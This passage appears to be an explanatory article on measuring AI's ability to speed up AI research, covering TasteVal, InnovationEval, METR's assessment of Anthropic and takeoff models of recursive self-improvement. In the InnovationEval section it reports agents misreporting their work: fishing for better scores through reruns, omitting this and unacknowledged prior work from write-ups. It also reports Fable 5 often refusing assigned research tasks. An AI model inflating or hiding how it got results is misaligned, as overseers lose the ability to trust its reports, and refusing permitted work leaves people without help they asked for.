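Models are still worse than experts at judging whether a result is meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

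Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. A good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

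### Tuning, combining and inventing

A high multiplier doesn't require a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' official solutions. A *tuned* solution follows an existing recipe, a *composed* one combines published parts, a *modified* one changes the structure of a part, and an *invented* one contains a part that no one has published. The more efficient runs mostly produced composed solutions. None of the 540 solutions was invented, and neither was any of the about 1,600 successful and failed experiments from the best runs.

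But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. Evidently nobody had much reason or opportunity to invent with 40 GPU-hours on these tasks, so TasteVal can't show whether models are worse at inventing than people.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, note that one of the largest speed-ups on a programming benchmark, 142-fold, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematical library. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, two AI contributions saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, while Muon, a training algorithm that people devised, saved 21 percent.

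The AI company Prime Intellect later had newer models work on the speedrun without internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the others, and the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. This supports the idea that tactical taste is a real skill that varies between models. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled existing ones.

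### InnovationEval: rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly with InnovationEval, in which agents try to match an advance that people have already made but the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Owen answers "No" to the title's question in the subtitle of the full report.

The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for post-training, the stage that follows a model's first training on text. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper came out too late to be in the training data of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents had no internet access. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

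Epoch AI measured success as a share of the improvement over the baseline that SDPO, the original paper's method, achieved. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that improvement on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the share fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time. This gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

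Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This can make a useless method look good. If a method's score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Epoch AI excluded these gains.

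The reviewers judged originality by comparing the write-ups with earlier work and with the models' own reasoning. Both write-ups described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them, even where the reasoning showed that a model had drawn on it. A company using these agents would need people to check every result, which would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

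Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it didn't mention in its account of the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble both finding the idea and carrying it out.

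### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from which models were tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was given both tests, and it scored below the best experts on TasteVal too. Its multiplier of 0.59 means the best expert got as far in about 24 hours as Sol did in 40. Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5 because it often refused to work on their tasks. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have multipliers well above 1 on TasteVal, and neither matched SDPO, even with apparent knowledge of it.

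The length of the task explains less. InnovationEval allowed 75 times as many GPU-hours, which should have made success easier if the agents could use them well. Short tasks can also be hard. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 had up to 24 hours on one GPU to improve on the baselines for problems from published research. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. In the successful run, it outperformed the method in a paper that a leading conference had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 has a multiplier of only 0.12 on TasteVal, so its poor record may be due more to the model than to the kind of task.

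The standard of comparison probably matters more. TasteVal compares models with people who started the same problem with the same budget, while InnovationEval compares them with a project that had already succeeded. If only one competent research project in ten produces a method as good as SDPO, nine in ten competent researchers would also fail the test. So a model that fails InnovationEval may still be as good as a typical researcher, but the result does show that the agents couldn't reliably produce the kind of advance that Patel's argument depends on.

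Both tests have a numerical score, so a lack of metrics can't explain the difference. In TasteVal, the only goal is a better score on hidden data, so a model that achieves this by adjusting familiar parts has completed the task. In InnovationEval, Epoch AI also wanted the improvement to come from a new method. No program could check that, and the agents pursued the score instead.

The tests also differ in how much performance depends on execution. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 did equally well with and without a separate coding agent, so writing code wasn't the main obstacle. On InnovationEval, even models that knew the method couldn't reproduce its full benefit. That weakness may not last, because a company can check an implementation against the published result and train models on such tasks.

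The two results are compatible. Current models can improve a training recipe quickly when they have a reliable score, and AI companies have a lot of such work. The models still depend on people for ideas for new methods and for an honest assessment of whether those ideas worked.

The rapid improvement on TasteVal may also be evidence of transfer. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training directly for tactical taste, in which case the improvement would be a by-product of general progress. That would be evidence for the route to self-improvement through better judgement. As with programming, though, direct training on related tasks could also explain the improvement.

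### Choosing which problems to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures strategic taste against expert opinion, which avoids waiting for a research programme to succeed or fail. Baig and colleagues asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and only pairs on which they reported strong confidence were kept. Human researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time, and Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time.

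Guessing would give 50 percent, so Fable 5 beat chance by little more than a third as much as the humans did. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so even Fable 5's advantage over chance is uncertain. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might change both figures. The experts' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

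*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces a test closer to real research, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work. They have already spent months on the question, so they can recognise a superficial answer, and the agent can't have read their answer, which is unpublished. People still choose the question, but the agent has to decide what would count as a convincing answer, because no script defines success. The title of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* states the outcome of the first two evaluations. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and each further evaluation requires authors who will share unpublished work and grade an agent's attempt at the same question.

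## METR's measurement of faster AI progress at Anthropic

TasteVal and the other tests measure how well a model does research on an assigned problem. They can't show how much sooner an AI company finishes its next model when its staff use the current one. METR tried to find that out from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to.

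### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw measurements from the two main stages of training, forecasts for a future model, and scores for models that Anthropic had not released. They dated each unreleased model by when most employees got access to it, because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

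Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic", but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR accepts no payment for its work, only access and free use of AI models. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

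### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor record of progress, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100 percent. METR's main measurement therefore uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. The method estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark at the same time. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

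s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If α_b is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and one 40 points above it scores 98 percent.

The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new one on the medium and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark put both models on one scale.

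The index becomes less reliable as models approach full marks. In the example, raising a model's ability from 40 to 50 points above the difficulty raises its score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, so a few lucky guesses or faulty questions can change the estimated ability a great deal. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

A deeper problem is that a point near the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as a point near the bottom. If an analyst assumes a different spread of task difficulty, the upper part of the scale can stretch or shrink, making recent progress look faster or slower even though no model's score has changed.

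### How much faster

METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In the main analysis, Anthropic's progress on AECI was 1.9 times as fast in the later period. The pseudonymous *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
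|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of the METR team | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about task difficulty. That assumption produces most of the spread in the second row. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to the other figures.

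METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier outside analysis, raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, inflating its scores. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

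The team's overall judgement draws on more than the index, including evidence that it could not publish. The team was not unanimous.

### Separating AI's share from compute and staff

A company's progress can speed up because it trains with more compute, hires more people, finds a better training method or gets more help from AI. METR had Anthropic's compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could not have settled whether it did. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview used more compute than the trend would suggest, but its author could not find reliable estimates.

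METR had more trouble separating the other causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons are redacted. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

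The 80 percent is a share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the additional 1, and Anthropic would progress at 1.2 without it. AI then multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the new rate is actually only 1.4, the same share means AI multiplies progress by about 1.3.

Cotra argues that individual researchers must have sped up far more than the company has. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Let g_C be the growth rate of compute and g_S the former growth rate of efficiency. To double total growth while compute grows as before, efficiency has to grow faster by a factor of

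(2(g_C + g_S) − g_C) / g_S = 2 + g_C/g_S.

This figure is 2.5 if compute was growing half as fast as efficiency, and 3 if both were growing equally fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times as much because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. With an exponent of 0.7 for labour instead of 0.5, the range of 4 to 9 becomes roughly 3 to 5.

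Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly treats this as very loose evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was four times as much output, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

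### What a doubling on well-specified tasks leaves open

AECI can include only gradable tasks, and METR says the link between AECI scores and wider ability is uncertain. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast on these tasks while their judgement improved no faster than before, and AECI would not show the difference. METR's capability update two weeks later could not show whether judgement had improved faster either, because it had too few judgement tasks to estimate a trend.

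Salvaggio's main objection is that companies train their models for checkable tasks, so scores on those tasks should be expected to rise. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real and that writing code is also checkable, but argues that getting better at such tasks doesn't imply that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

This describes the index accurately. However, METR measured the speed of the company, including the people who supply the judgement. By Amdahl's law, AI could double the pace of research even if up to half of the original work still took people as long as before. METR's finding therefore supports the second route to self-improvement, which doesn't require AI to have good judgement, but it isn't evidence for or against the first. It also doesn't show how much further the second route can go before the remaining human work limits the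 pace.

The faster progress METR measured in October came mostly from AI helping people, and METR found no sign that people had become unnecessary. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

### The redactions and the risk report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose redactions and whether a finding depended on them. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

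Anthropic said it made the redactions because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose post Brinsa cites, defended the redactions for the same reason but conceded that they would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

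Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a measurement of which training changes worked would be useful to a competitor. But the redactions cover the claims outsiders most need to check. Readers outside the company can examine the argument about AECI, which METR itself gives wide error margins, but not the evidence about AI's share or bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the study and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

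Anthropic's public risk report in August also omitted details that METR saw in the private version. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in this, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

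Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at this number. In Cotra's summary, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

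METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier edition, the February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, since Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own figures that appear to show faster change than METR found, but none of them measures how fast models improve. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people hand over the easier work first, that share can rise quickly while they still make the hardest decisions. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which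 Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 percent.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share measures only who wrote the code, so it leaves out the considerable judgement an engineer contributes by describing a change, correcting it twice and approving it. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

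Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless tried to infer a productivity gain from the eightfold rise. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality and concision is the weakest part, because an AI can raise the line count by writing longer code than a person would for the same work.

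OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, puts typical use at about $600 per researcher per day in September. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. These sums are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers for the text its agents process, not on what the company itself pays. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) bases its estimate on the same kind of data. If use doubled every month, $600 a day would pass $2 million a day within a year. That much use by every researcher seems implausible, so growth will probably slow whether or not research speeds up.

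OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its figures on agents and code, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It also said it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

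### A single speed-up or a loop

In Mowshowitz's alarmed reading of METR's assessment, if the pace of progress has already doubled and nothing prevents further acceleration, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would be several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known takeoff scenario. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, but others evidently were. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

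The extrapolation assumes a particular shape of progress. If Anthropic's index had been rising 15 points a year, a larger model might add 15 points at once, after which the index would go back to rising 15 points a year. A better way of working might raise the rate to 30 points a year and leave it there. Only a self-feeding loop leads to an intelligence explosion, because each gain makes the next one come sooner, so the rate goes from 15 to 30 and keeps rising.

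METR's data count against explaining the faster progress as a single jump. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone would fit a large jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the trend otherwise unchanged, but later unreleased models kept improving quickly. However, when dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fit quite well. If that explanation is right, part of the faster progress METR measured was a one-time jump.

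A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread, argues that the pace of progress increased only once, and lastingly. OpenAI's pace on the public version of the index doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the increase. Anthropic's pace did not increase until late 2025, when it rose by a similar factor. The writer suggests that this may be the same improvement in training, reaching Anthropic a year later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, one would expect a company that had made both changes to be progressing four times as fast as before, and neither company is.

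This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but it conflicts with the estimate that AI now causes most of the acceleration. METR saw much more data than nostalgebraist did, but outsiders can't check how it ruled out a late benefit from reasoning training. OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on agents. Its models' loss on company code began to fall much faster in February 2026. This could be the missing second change, unless the delayed scaling that gw proposed caused it.

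Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's evidence strong that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. Readers have tended to merge these two conclusions. Continued acceleration requires a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research in total, and more research produces better models.

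Davidson thinks the first stage looks much stronger than it did before, since a moderate improvement in models brought a large increase in labour. The second stage is less certain. The doubled pace counts against the most pessimistic economists, because more labour could not have produced it if researchers could do little without extra compute for experiments. A shortage of compute could still slow research later, and Davidson always considered this version of the objection more plausible. The third stage looks a little stronger, because some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

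*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, and a year is short enough that the slowest parts of the self-improvement loop may only start to limit progress later. In June, Anthropic itself said that people may be unable to review code as fast as Claude writes it, which could become a bottleneck.

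Salvaggio suggests another. The agents in a self-improving system would be copies with the same training, so they might converge on the same ideas and amplify their own mistakes. At Anthropic, people still redirect the work when this happens, so an assessment made there in 2026 can't show how such a system would behave without them. Even with human direction, progress accelerates only if each round of improvement more than offsets the added difficulty of the next.

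## Takeoff models: how slow progress in judgement changes the forecast

Suppose 80 percent of a research team's time goes into checkable work, and AI makes that work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 for the checkable part and 20 for the rest, so the team works about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the checkable part took no time, the project would still need 20 hours, so the team could work at most five times as fast.

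This is Amdahl's law again. If a share h of the work keeps its old pace and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Share at the old pace | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

After the first tenfold gain, speeding up the checkable work further adds little. In the 20 percent case, making the checkable work another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the remaining judgement work instead would raise it to 5.6.

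### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same way. Suppose a researcher spends six hours choosing each experiment and four hours coding it, and one in five experiments works. An improvement then takes 50 hours on average. If the researcher didn't choose carefully, only one experiment in 20 would work and an improvement would take 80 hours of coding, so choosing carefully is worthwhile.

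If AI cuts the coding to 24 minutes per experiment, an improvement takes 32 hours with the old routine, but only 8 if the researcher tries everything instead of choosing. Trying everything is more than six times as fast as the original process, even though the formula puts the limit at 1.7 times because choosing took 60 percent of the original time. Many quick trials can replace the researcher's judgement in this way, but they use four times as much computing per improvement and help only if somebody can easily tell which experiment worked.

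The share of work that cannot be checked can also turn out to be larger than it looked. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any task people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, but by Narayanan's account they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

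### The condition for accelerating growth

A bottleneck limits how much a given AI system speeds up research. An intelligence explosion also requires each speed-up to bring about another, which METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls "self-sustaining acceleration". It avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback from better models to model improvement, and others only to growth faster than exponential.

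Economists who study research often use an equation of this form:

g = a · R^λ · S^(−β).

S is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling S means the same ability takes half the computing power. Its growth rate is g, R is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets with more effort, and it is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, research effort has to grow by about 78 percent for every doubling of S to keep g constant.

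Once AI does all the research, it can supply that growth itself. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S and the equation becomes

g ∝ S^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, each improvement still helps with the next, but the added difficulty outweighs the help and growth slows.

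With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 7 percent. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about seven and a half months, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 15 months, though real software would run into some limit first. With λ at 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the pace by about 7 percent. If the first doubling again takes a month, ten doublings take about 14 months, which still makes software about a thousand times as efficient. A fast takeoff therefore depends on the initial pace as well as on r.

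Progress could be fast at first. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past progress in software that feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden, also writing for Forethought, used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which allows both an explosion and a gradual slowdown. Davidson's older model of the whole transition was about as uncertain. Its median takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to a comment under *The AI explosion might never happen*.

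The equation also leaves out how long each trip around the loop takes. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless this generation time rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential if it doesn't. A generation includes testing the new model, and some of the model's qualities take weeks or months of real use to assess. Slow checking could therefore rule out the most extreme kind of explosion even if AI did all of the research.

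### Human judgement in the growth equation

If people still supply the judgement, research effort no longer rises in proportion to S. Suppose effort combines AI labour A and human judgement H as A^(1−w) · H^w, and H stays fixed. Doubling S then raises effort by less than a factor of two, and growth accelerates only if

(1 − w) · r > 1.

With w at 0.2, growth accelerates only if r is above 1.25. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, which would be high enough for growth to accelerate without people, but is too low when w is 0.2.

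This version favours AI because it assumes that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of judgement, which the bottleneck formula rules out. Under that formula, if judgement takes a fifth of the work and doesn't speed up, research effort levels off at five times its former amount. Progress jumps and then slows as improvements get harder, however high r is. An explosion can't happen until AI can do the judging too, so its date depends on how fast AI judgement improves.

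### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The most detailed public model of this process comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It follows AI through several milestones. AI counts as an "automated coder" when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a superhuman AI researcher when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone, the top-expert-dominating AI, beats top experts at virtually every task.

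The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen, and their assumptions lead to very different dates.

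The August update therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If uplift is 1.5, for example, doubling the extra 0.5 three times gives 4, which brings uplift to 5. The forecasters estimated the doubling time and extrapolated to the uplift they expect from an automated coder, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

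Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a great deal in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. The August model had put the chance of seeing that by November below 4 percent even for Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group. Using several methods, the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

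| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
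| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Filtering means running the full model many times with different settings and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In most of these runs, AI already had good research taste in September, about equal to a median human researcher's in the middle case. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

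Most of the methods depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's own figures or both, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Filtering also treats the 1.7 as known, but METR's team would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI's share were still 80 percent, the part due to AI would then be about 1.2. Few of the August model's runs matched the estimate, so the February date comes from settings that the model's builders had thought unlikely. They have not been able to say with confidence where the model went wrong.

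Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that when growth compounds, a small change in how fast it accelerates can greatly shift the forecast date.

### Bodkin's variant: success at scale and real value

The AI Futures model has a single setting for how fast research taste improves. Its value is 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. A researcher 3 standard deviations above average has better taste than all but about one in 740. On this assumption, AI could go from average taste to that of the best researcher in a large company in a year, or sooner if progress speeds up.

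Ron Bodkin thinks this is too fast for one part of taste. In a variant of the model published on 18 November, he splits research into a chain of steps (ronbodkin, 2026, *AI Takeoff*). AI finds an improvement in a small test, and judgement determines how good the experiments are. The company then runs the best result at full scale, where only part of the gain survives. And only part of the gain measured at scale has real value, such as making the model more useful or more original. Bodkin calls this share *validity*. If a change improves the small test by 10 percent, 60 percent of that gain survives at scale, and validity is one half, then the real gain is 3 percent.

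A company can check whether a gain survives at scale by running the experiment, so Bodkin assumes that AI's taste for which gains will scale improves at the same rate as in the original model. Validity is harder to check, because the company has to notice when an AI is gaming the measure and test it on real work. Bodkin cites Cindy Wu's objection to Patel and Reed's argument about deployment, and assumes that taste for validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress. Bodkin's model also divides researchers' time between coding, judging experiments and overseeing agents.

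If both kinds of taste improve at the original rate, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in June 2027. Slowing one kind to a sixth of that rate moves the date to February 2029, 20 months later. Counted from publication, the wait grows from about 7 months to 27.

The delay is less than sixfold because taste for validity improves by 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, not per calendar year. When research runs at four times that pace, taste for validity improves by 2 standard deviations in a calendar year. This assumes a weak form of transfer, in which faster work on checkable problems also speeds up learning about validity.

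Reed's argument suggests a more pessimistic assumption: if AI can learn what has real value only from customers, courts and markets, a faster laboratory doesn't speed up that learning. At 0.5 standard deviations per calendar year, going from average to three standard deviations above it would take six years. Some feedback would come faster as more people used AI, but much of it would still depend on how long projects take. Validity could also fall as AI gets better at raising the measured score, as happened when researchers trained models hard against an imperfect reward model. Either slow feedback or falling validity could push the date well beyond 2029.

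### How fast does this judgement improve?

Nobody has measured taste for validity in standard deviations, so both 0.5 and 3 are guesses. The closest evidence comes from tests that measure choosing a goal separately from pursuing it.

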